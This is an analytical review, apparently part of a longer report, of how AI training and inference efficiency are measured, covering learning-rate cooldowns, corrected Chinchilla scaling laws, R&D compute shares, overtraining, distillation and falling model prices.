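The disagreement is partly about what "schedule" means. Kaplan and colleagues' warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models with small budgets had to use extra data to get past it. Correcting this changed the exponent by 0.10, nearly a third of the total difference. Porian and colleagues think Hoffmann and colleagues meant only the later fall in the learning rate, because Hoffmann and colleagues' supporting experiment varied nothing else, but they accept that the claim could be read to include warm-up. On that reading, Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right.

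Despite this result, efficiency gains measured from unfinished runs can be misleading. To find the best model size for a budget, researchers need to know only which model has the lowest loss, and a constant learning rate can raise all the losses without much changing which model that is. A fixed-performance measure, however, depends on the losses themselves. Porian and colleagues found that lowering the rate at the end of training reduced them substantially, and that the benefit grew with compute. Comparing small and large runs without this final phase would therefore introduce a bias that grows with scale.

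Omitting the last layer removed 94% of the parameters from Porian and colleagues' smallest model but only 8% from their largest, and an error that varies this much with model size can change the slope of a trend. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced errors into the parameter counts behind Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis. The main results held despite sizeable errors. Additive and systematic errors affected them most, and could make the nearly constant ratio of tokens to parameters rise or fall.

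### Making unfinished runs readable

Developers can avoid much of the schedule problem by keeping the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowering it in a short final phase, the cooldown. A checkpoint from the constant phase still makes the model look worse than it is, but a developer can cool down a copy of it to see what a shorter run would have achieved, while the original run continues.

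*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with the cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls along a cosine curve over the whole run. For a model with 210 million parameters, a cooldown over the last 20% of training almost perfectly matched the best cosine run at several training lengths. In a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps was nearly enough to match the cosine schedule. A model with 1 billion parameters had an average benchmark score of 46.20 with a cooldown and 46.26 with the cosine schedule.

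The method also takes much less compute to produce a full curve of comparable results, because researchers can train each model once and branch off several cooldowns instead of starting a new run for every training length. Hägele and colleagues estimate that Hoffmann and colleagues' set of models would have taken 2.4 × 10^23 operations this way instead of 5.6 × 10^23. They accept Porian and colleagues' finding that a constant learning rate is enough to identify the best ratio of data to model size, but maintain that measuring a model's actual performance requires a cooldown.

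Developers now use such branches in large training runs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes three for a model with 8 billion parameters, ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores rose rapidly in each branch once the learning rate began to fall. By the 6ND rule, the branches give results at about 1, 2 and 3 × 10^23 operations. To find when the model could first match an old target, the developers would need to place more branches around that point and include each cooldown's operations in the total.

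Averaging the parameters from recent steps approximates a cooldown without extra training, because it cancels some of the bouncing. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging greatly improved checkpoints from a constant-rate run but did not fully match a cooldown. In a cosine run, the averaged checkpoints came close to the results of shorter cosine runs. Researchers might therefore recover usable learning curves from older runs if the developers saved enough checkpoints.

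The size of the correction depends on how researchers measure performance. *Don't Pay Attention* (2025), which proposes a new language-model design, reports a loss of 3.308 with a constant learning rate and 3.218 with a cosine schedule starting from the same peak. The constant-rate model still did slightly better on benchmarks, though the experiment used only 10 billion tokens. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that some benchmark scores rose during the cooldown while others did not.

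A cooldown also leaves the other settings unchanged. A developer who wanted the best model after 2.1 trillion tokens might have chosen a different model size, batch size or peak learning rate than one planning for 6.3 trillion. In the invented example, where a model passes 80% accuracy after 40 units of compute, a cooldown branch would bring that figure closer to the 15 units a fully tuned run needs. Closing the rest of the gap would require redesigning the run to reach 80% accuracy with as little compute as possible, as entrants in training speedruns do for their targets.

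## What a focus on headline scores leaves unreported

Researchers have had little reason to redesign a training run to match an old score with less compute, because doing so sets no new record. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) classified 60 papers from three leading conferences, ACL (language), NeurIPS (machine learning in general) and CVPR (computer vision), by whether their main claimed contribution was better accuracy, better efficiency, both or something else. Accuracy was a target in 90% of the ACL papers, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 75% of the CVPR papers. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers argued for a new efficiency result.

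The sample is small. Every published share is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 papers per conference, so one paper would move a share by five points. At NeurIPS, 55% of papers included mathematical results about how fast a method's error falls with more steps or examples. Counting these would improve the conference's showing on efficiency, but they seldom come with a measured amount of compute. Schwartz and colleagues also counted speed and model size as efficiency, and they note that most work on efficient vision models was about inference. The share of papers about training efficiency was therefore probably lower than their overall efficiency figures.

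*On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (2023) reports a later count, based on Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results. It found that over 80% of papers gave accuracy-type metrics rather than efficiency metrics, and that 10 of the 20 benchmarks examined had no efficiency results. Neither count covers the years after 2023, and comparing them cannot show whether the focus on accuracy weakened between 2019 and 2023, because the earlier one covers what researchers claimed as their main contribution rather than which metrics they reported.

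Even researchers who work on training speed often report it in ways that are hard to compare. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, classified more than 200 papers on faster training and found that the papers measured efficiency in different units, which ranked the methods inconsistently. Users care about training time, but it depends on the hardware and software. FLOP counts avoid that problem but leave out the time a chip spends moving data.

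Bartoldson and colleagues showed how far the number of operations and running time can diverge by timing versions of ResNet-50 on a batch of 128 images. Replacing its large matrices with products of smaller ones cut the number of operations substantially but made the network slower. Removing batch normalisation made it much faster but barely changed the number of operations. The network spent most of its time waiting for memory, whereas arithmetic was usually the bottleneck in Hernandez and Brown's own research.

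Some published speed-ups come with worse model performance. In its developers' experiments, Selective-Backprop, which skips part of the calculation for some training examples, ran 3.5 times as fast as standard training but reached lower accuracy. Standard training would also finish sooner if it could stop at that lower accuracy, so the 3.5-fold figure overstates the speed-up at equal accuracy.

### Two measures of the peak

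The most widely cited trends in AI track peak performance. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, combines scores from many benchmarks, nearly 40 at its launch. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve relating a model's general capability to its expected score, and it estimates all the curves and capabilities together. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on it.

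Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among models without this training had risen by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, used data going back to 2021 and dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15.

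METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task, and most of the tasks are in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. At the ECI's launch, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every 130 days, which closely matches METR's figure.

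Doubling times and time horizons both depend on the choice of tests. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days. Switching to the new set lowered the measured time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the models had not changed. Estimates for the strongest models are also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR little basis for an upper limit.

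Even perfect tests would not turn either trend into a measure of efficiency, because neither uses training compute as an input. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's score depends only on effective compute:

score = constant + k × log(C × G)

where C is training compute, G is the efficiency gain and k sets how many points each increase is worth. Multiplying C × G by 12 raises the score by the same amount however a developer does it. One developer might use 12 times the compute with the old methods. Another might use three times the compute with methods four times as efficient, and a third might use half the compute with methods 24 times as efficient. On a chart of scores, the three look identical. Reasoning models add another unknown, since they also use more compute to answer each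 question.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's data, shows why the mixture matters. It forecasts that the time horizon will grow more slowly once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. On this view, part of the recent speed came from rapidly expanding a kind of training that started very small, and that expansion has to slow when it reaches the limits of the budget.

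### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a gain equal to about ten and a half months of progress at the current rate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though the exact amounts are uncertain. This is contrary to the usual assumption that better models take more compute.

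The reason is how OpenAI divided the compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then adapts it to useful tasks, and until recently took about a hundredth as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind reasoning models let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, which makes the whole run about nine times cheaper. Epoch AI calls the estimate rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

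OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to because that would have taken more experiments, more training data for the new stage and more time, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. OpenAI made a large gain in efficiency, which it pursued to release a better model quickly.

The line Epoch AI fitted to the leading reasoning models passes through 150.07 on the day of GPT-5's release, almost exactly GPT-5's score. Some agreement is expected because GPT-5 is one of the 13 models used to fit the line, but a reader of the chart would have no reason to suspect that training compute had fallen.

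Estimating unreported compute from the general trend can also mislead. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, a rate that implies a 56-fold increase in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet most state-of-the-art models released in that time used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI, because the largest runs did not always produce the best models. For most of these models, assuming 56-fold growth would overstate compute's contribution to the increase in effective compute by a factor of at least 19, and understate the contribution of better methods by the same factor.

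### When developers do not publish their compute

Separating methods from compute therefore requires compute figures for individual models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds such figures to its capability scores and finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. But these figures are most often missing where progress is fastest. In the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a team member says compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones.

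Developers that release their models' parameters tend to publish more about how they trained them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 partly because their developers described the training in detail. It could not cover the methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep secret. If those methods are more efficient than the published ones, trends based on open models will understate how efficient the best training has become.

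When a developer gives the number of parameters and training tokens, anyone can apply the 6ND rule. Otherwise, analysts work from what they can learn about chips, training time or spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, connect operations and dollars as follows:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

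Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training program achieves. Denain and Wu assume that utilisation in pre-training is mostly 15% to 35% and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On the chip they use, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^24 operations would cost about $1.2 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $5.6 million at the lowest utilisation and highest price. An analyst who knew only the cost of a run could estimate its compute only to within the same nearly fivefold range.

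The estimates are weaker still for reinforcement learning, where the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks. Denain and Wu estimate utilisation for this stage at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. When a developer gives too little information even for this method, Denain and Wu use a wide range, such as $5 million to $51 million for Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

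Privileged access can solve the problem for one company, but the public may still be unable to check the findings. In November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data, including its training compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that it was confident faster growth in compute was not the cause. METR could not have reached that conclusion from the scores alone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

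### What happens before the final run

Schwartz and colleagues describe the computation needed to produce an AI result as proportional to E × D × H, where E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the amount of training data and H is the number of experiments. The 6ND rule accounts for E and D but treats H as 1. In practice H can be very large. One DeepMind project they mention tried 1,500 combinations of settings for a single network design, and they note that researchers often under-report such experiments.

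Denain and Wu estimated the share of the total that goes into final runs. For MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, they took spending on research and development (R&D) compute from documents the companies published before going public in January 2026. They estimated the cost of training each company's released models, assuming a one-quarter delay between spending and release. Their OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The last column below is calculated from the shares.

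| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on the uncertain estimate for Hailuo. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers it to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research for those models. Z.ai's disclosure covers only compute it bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

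These are shares of spending. The shares of operations are probably less lopsided, because experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so each dollar buys fewer operations than it would in a final run. Much of the research also serves later models, so it is hard to say how much to attribute to each model.

Some counts also omit part of the final run, because they apply 6ND only to the pre-training data and leave out reinforcement learning. This made little difference when post-training used a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning post-training can grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would go from a hundredth of pre-training compute to equal it in eight months, and a count of pre-training alone would then miss half the run's compute.

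Where the compute count begins matters most for methods that rely on heavy search. Suppose a hand-designed network needs 100 units of compute to reach a target, and an automated search finds a design that needs 25. If we count only final runs, the new design is four times as efficient. But suppose the search tried 12,800 candidates and used a quarter of a unit on each. Schwartz and colleagues describe a real search in which Google researchers trained about that many. The search would have used 3,200 units, so finding the new design and training it once would take about 32 times as much compute as training the old one.

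The search can still pay off if many developers use its result. When n training runs share the cost, the gain is

gain = old compute ÷ (new compute + search compute ÷ n)

In the example, the search breaks even at about 43 runs, and after 1,000 runs the gain is 3.5-fold. Leaving out the search is reasonable for a developer who downloads the finished design, but it understates the compute the field used to make the advance. EfficientNet-b0's 44-fold gain over AlexNet also leaves out a search, so it is a gain for later users.

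The basic Transformer took 12 times less compute to train than Seq2Seq, but that gain disappears when all the training runs in the paper that introduced the Transformer are counted. Barnett added up those runs and got 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, about the same as Seq2Seq's training run alone. This comparison is harsh on the Transformer because the total includes a larger version built for a higher score, and because it leaves out the experiments that Seq2Seq's developers must also have run. If those experiments brought Seq2Seq's total to 12 times the compute of its reported run, the 12-fold gain would return.

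Leaving out R&D compute distorts the measured rate of progress only if the ratio of R&D compute to final-run compute changes over time, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Barnett finds that the compute used for published innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used for the largest training runs grew fivefold. But his totals omit failed and preliminary experiments, and he has no figure for how many innovations each new model required.

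The ratio of total development compute to final training compute probably rose at OpenAI in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It therefore thinks GPT-5 likely took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. Both spending figures draw on press reports and projections, and they cover all of OpenAI's research. A competitor that learned the finished method could have benefited from the smaller training run without paying for the research that led to it.

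### Why peak scores still matter

For many readers, what a model cost to train is secondary. A company deciding whether to automate a task, or a government assessing a dangerous capability, needs to know what the best available system can do. Peak scores measure that directly, and outsiders can check them because testing a model requires only access to it. Epoch AI runs some of its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which limits the effect of selective reporting by developers. Some developers still tune their models to particular benchmarks, so the index can overstate what those models can do.

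Schwartz and colleagues criticize expensive record-setting research but still call it valuable, and they want efficiency to be an additional goal. Finding out how far larger models and more data can improve performance is itself a scientific result, and in 2019 extra compute was still improving it, though with diminishing returns.

The pursuit of records also produces efficient methods, because a developer already using its full compute budget can get a better model only by using that compute better. Hoffmann and colleagues, looking for the best model a given budget could train, found that developers should train smaller models on more data. Many useful ideas also begin in small experiments. About half of the 36 innovations that Barnett traced in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors were developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Meta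 and DeepSeek then used them to build the strongest open models of their time.

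## How the aim of cheap, fast inference changes training compute

Many developers care less about record scores than about how much compute a model needs to run. A company that answers millions of questions a day uses compute on every one, and a phone has only a small chip and a battery. Developers can reduce this compute by finding a design that does less work per example, which usually lowers training compute too. They can also shrink the model and make up for the lost quality with more training data, which can greatly increase training compute.

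### Image models built for phones

In image recognition, designing models to run with less compute also helped make training more efficient. MobileNet and ShuffleNet, both designed this way, set records for training efficiency in the AlexNet count. Training takes about three times as many operations per image as running the model, so a design that halves the operations needed to run the model also halves those needed to train it on each image. This explains ShuffleNet's records better than MobileNet's, which came mostly from needing fewer passes through the data.

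Hernandez and Brown also looked briefly at how much compute models need to run. ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with an 18-fold gain in inference efficiency over five years, a doubling every 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 with a 10-fold gain over three and a half years, a doubling every 13 months. These rates are close to the 16-month doubling time they found for training, which suggests that the two kinds of efficiency might improve at similar speeds. However, they had far fewer results for inference.

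Even within the ShuffleNet family, the model that took the least compute to run was probably not the one that took the least to train. The version in the training count performs only 5.5 times fewer operations per image than AlexNet, so the 18-fold figure presumably comes from a smaller version. The standard size was already about right for minimizing training compute.

### When cost measures disagree

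Inference efficiency can be measured by a model's parameter count, the number of operations it performs or the time it takes to produce an output, and these measures can rank the same models differently. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) identifies three cases where the choice of measure matters: when models reuse parameters, when they use only some of their parameters for each input, and when they differ in how much of their work a chip can do in parallel.

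A model that passes its input through the same layer 12 times stores one layer's parameters but performs 12 layers' worth of operations. A mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, has many parameters but performs few operations, because it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. For such a model, N in the 6ND and 2N rules must count only the parameters that each token uses. Speed also depends on how many operations can run at the same time, since a chip has to wait when each operation depends on the last. A developer who wants fast answers may therefore choose a design with more operations, which would count as a loss of efficiency when measured in FLOPs.

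Reasoning models add another source of disagreement because they differ in how many tokens they generate before answering. The compute for one answer is roughly 2N times the number of tokens, so a model half the size that generates three times as many tokens uses 50% more compute per answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models on CogniLoad, a reasoning test, and found only a moderate correlation (0.63) between their ranking by accuracy and their ranking by correct answers per token. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy, 76% and 75%, but used an average of 6,232 and 14,416 tokens, respectively. GPT-5 was more accurate than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but less efficient per token.

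Part of Gemini's low efficiency came from answers cut off at the token limit, so a higher limit might have changed its position. Token counts also don't account for model size. If o4-mini performed more than 2.3 times as many operations per token as Gemini, it would use more compute overall.

### Why developers overtrain language models

Running a language model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, so the most direct way to make it cheaper is to use fewer parameters. In the scaling law, this raises the loss term that depends on model size. The developer can compensate by training on more data, which lowers the term that depends on data. This practice, called overtraining, uses more training compute than necessary to reach the same loss, but produces a model that is cheaper to run.

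Calculating the extra compute requires accurate constants, and the ones that Hoffmann and colleagues published are not accurate enough. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours and positions of points in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. They found two errors. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run, and the fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the second error. The corrected formula is

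L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The correction matters a lot for overtraining. The original constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. By their unrounded formula, a model half Chinchilla's size could have matched its loss with 8% less training compute. The corrected formula gives a best ratio of about 20, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods. The correction also lowers the estimated saving over Gopher from about fourfold to about twofold.

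For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a parameter penalty of 0.0815 and a data penalty of 0.0752. Halving the number of parameters raises the parameter penalty to 0.1037. Keeping the loss the same then requires a data penalty of 0.0530, which takes 3.65 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 35 billion × 3.65 trillion, or 7.7 × 10^23 operations, 1.3 times Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23.

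The smaller model saves 70 billion operations on every token it processes after training. It repays the extra training compute after

(7.66 − 5.88) × 10^23 ÷ (7 × 10^10) ≈ 2.5 trillion tokens

The same calculation for other sizes gives the following results, all at the same loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute relative to Chinchilla | Compute per token served relative to Chinchilla | Tokens served before the extra training pays off |
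|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | 1 | Not applicable |
| 52.5 billion | 1.9 trillion | 37 | 1.04 | 0.75 | 0.7 trillion |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29.4 trillion | 1,680 | 5.2 | 0.25 | 24 trillion |

Training a model 25% smaller than Chinchilla to the same loss takes only 4% more compute, because near the compute-optimal mix of parameters and data, extra data can make up for missing parameters at nearly the same total. Training compute rises steeply as the model shrinks further. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size uses less compute than Chinchilla over training and inference combined after 24 trillion inference tokens, but it needs about 66 trillion to beat a half-size model. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, no amount of data would be enough to match Chinchilla's loss, because the loss due to limited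 parameters alone exceeds Chinchilla's losses from limited parameters and limited data combined.

The last row is the least reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of 2,085 for the data constant has a standard error of 1,293, and 1,680 tokens per parameter is far above the ratios researchers usually test. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models to check a scaling law that includes inference. Quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but formulas fitted only to typical ratios overestimated how much the extra tokens would help. The quarter-size model would therefore probably need more than 5.2 times Chinchilla's training compute.

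Sardana and colleagues concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than Hoffmann and colleagues advised. This roughly agrees with the table, where the half-size model saves enough inference compute over a billion requests to make up for its extra training compute if each request takes about 2,500 tokens, including the tokens the model reads.

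Developers have trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues list Meta's Llama-2-7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, and Google's Gemma-7B, trained on 6 trillion, which is about 290 and 860 tokens per parameter. These ratios are about 14 and 43 times the recommended 20, though Roberts and colleagues' appendix mistakenly gives the ratios themselves as the multiples. By the corrected formula, a developer who did not care about running costs could match a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens with just over half the training compute, and one trained on 6 trillion tokens with about 30%. Both estimates are only illustrations, because Meta and Google used different data and designs from Hoffmann and colleagues.

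Overtraining lowers measured training efficiency, but like the other biases, it distorts the trend only if the amount of overtraining changes over time. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given loss eightfold in two years, so that efficiency doubles every 8 months. If developers moved from Chinchilla's mix to that of the half-size model over those two years, the measured gain would be about sixfold and the doubling time about 9 months. If they moved to the quarter-size model's mix, the measured gain would be 1.5-fold and the doubling time more than three years.

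An analyst who knows a model's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D) can correct for much of this by using a scaling law to estimate how much compute the best mix of the two would have needed. Analysts can't make this correction for models whose developers keep these numbers secret.

### Models that get many attempts

Overtraining pays off sooner when a model tries each problem many times. Roberts and colleagues studied repeated sampling, where a model makes k independent attempts and succeeds if any of them is correct. If each attempt has probability p of being right, the chance of success is

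1 − (1 − p)^k

A small model that answers correctly 2% of the time has a 42% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 27 independent attempts, which is higher than the 30% chance of a large model that can make only one attempt.

Roberts and colleagues set separate limits on training compute (6ND) and inference compute (2Nk), so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts with the same inference compute. They fitted two formulas, one that adds a term for the number of attempts to the usual scaling law and one that predicts the success rate directly. The data came from 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Of these, 85 came from Porian and colleagues' study of scaling laws, and Roberts and colleagues added 21 that were heavily overtrained. Under both formulas, heavy overtraining was the better choice.

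The trained models supported the prediction. With 2.56 × 10^19 operations for training and 2 × 10^9 for inference, the best overtrained model beat the best model with a conventional mix of parameters and training data on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the inference budget allowed about 27 attempts by a model with 37 million parameters, which succeeded 49.9% of the time, and about two by a model with 455 million, which succeeded 27.3% of the time. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter.

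The two models used the same training compute, so which one is more efficient depends on how researchers measure performance. The conventional mix does better on single-pass loss, because that is what it minimises, while the small model does better on success within a fixed inference budget. A trend based on loss would therefore show a move towards such models as a decline in efficiency, even if they solved more problems for the same total compute.

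It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. All the checkpoints had fewer than a billion parameters, but Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to training budgets of 10^25 operations, about 390,000 times their largest run. Success rates on some tasks were very low, such as 1.4% against 0.3% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks, but the recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to adapt. Repeated attempts also help only if someone can tell which answer is right, for example by running a program's tests.

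### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation is another way to get a good small model. The small model, called the student, can train on text generated by a larger model, called the teacher, or learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the single token that came next, because they also show which other tokens were plausible.

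Counting only the student's training run leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and to produce its outputs. Suppose Chinchilla teaches a student with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, and the student matches an ordinary model that took 1.26 × 10^23 operations to train. The measured gain depends on how much of the teacher's compute is counted.

| What the count includes | Operations | Apparent result compared with the ordinary model |
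|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 0.42 × 10^23 | 3 times less compute |
| Student's training and teacher's outputs | 1.82 × 10^23 | 1.4 times more |
| Student's training, teacher's outputs and teacher's training | 7.7 × 10^23 | 6 times more |

If the developer had already built the teacher to serve customers, the widest count is too high and the second row is a fair estimate of the extra compute. The developer could also train several students on the same teacher outputs. The first row is right only for someone who gets the outputs free. In this example, the developer would save no training compute by distilling, but might still do it to get a model that is cheaper to run.

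Distillation and overtraining therefore bias the record in opposite directions, and a developer can use both on the same small model. Their net effect on a trend depends on how quickly each has spread, and outsiders cannot tell that from the model's size and score alone.

### Falling prices as a substitute for compute figures

Developers publish prices far more often than training compute, so some researchers measure efficiency by how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, which cover science at graduate level (GPQA Diamond), mathematics of the kind set in competitions (Mock AIME) and real software problems (SWE-bench Verified).

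They multiplied tokens by price to get the cost of running each benchmark, then estimated how that cost changed over time at a constant score. Their main analysis left out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, since a buyer would have no reason to choose it. In this analysis, prices fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on Mock AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was similar to the one for GPQA Diamond, but it used only 13 data points and was also compatible with no fall.

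Prices can fall because chips get cheaper, because sellers accept lower profits or because models need less computation. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The researchers attributed the faster fall in closed models' prices to growing competition. They then divided the rate at which open-weight prices fell by the rate for hardware costs, to isolate the effect of models needing less computation. The competition row below is the rate for all models divided by the rate for open-weight ones.

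| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| More competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Remaining fall, attributed to algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Both benchmarks give an estimate of about threefold a year for algorithmic progress, but the 90% confidence intervals are wide, from 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 for Mock AIME. The hardware adjustment may also be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar. Using that rise in performance per dollar instead would increase the GPQA Diamond estimate from 3.2 to 3.5.

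The choice of models matters more. Across all open-weight models, including those that were poor value, the hardware-adjusted factor on GPQA Diamond was 0.85, which means no measurable progress. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers were optimising many of those models for other things, such as speed or different skills. The rate also depends on the required score. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

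None of these rates measures training efficiency. A company that hosts an open-weight model did not pay to train it, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of inference alone. In the Chinchilla example, the half-size model would halve the price per token and count as a twofold gain, even though the model took 30% more compute to train. Gundlach and colleagues say that their "algorithmic" factor also includes distillation and better training data.

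Costs have risen for buyers who always want the best model. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the top scorer on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores improved at about half the usual rate.

### How much prices have really fallen

Estimates of how fast prices have fallen vary widely. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) summarises two from Epoch AI. The first, from 2025, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the required score. The second, from 2026, found that the price of the cheapest way to complete a task at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

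Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower rates partly to their method. Epoch AI's first study tracked the price per token, which misses the extra tokens that reasoning models use. It also covered the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and included far fewer models for each benchmark.

Zhu's own estimate is much lower still. He matched 21,024 listed prices to a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores, then estimated how the price per token changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Other reasonable treatments of the capability scores give falls of 29% to 59%.

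Much of the gap arises because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest models that reach a given score. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest listing among highly capable models, the price per token still fell only about 2.3-fold a year. The periods and score thresholds also differ, so the studies do not directly contradict each other.

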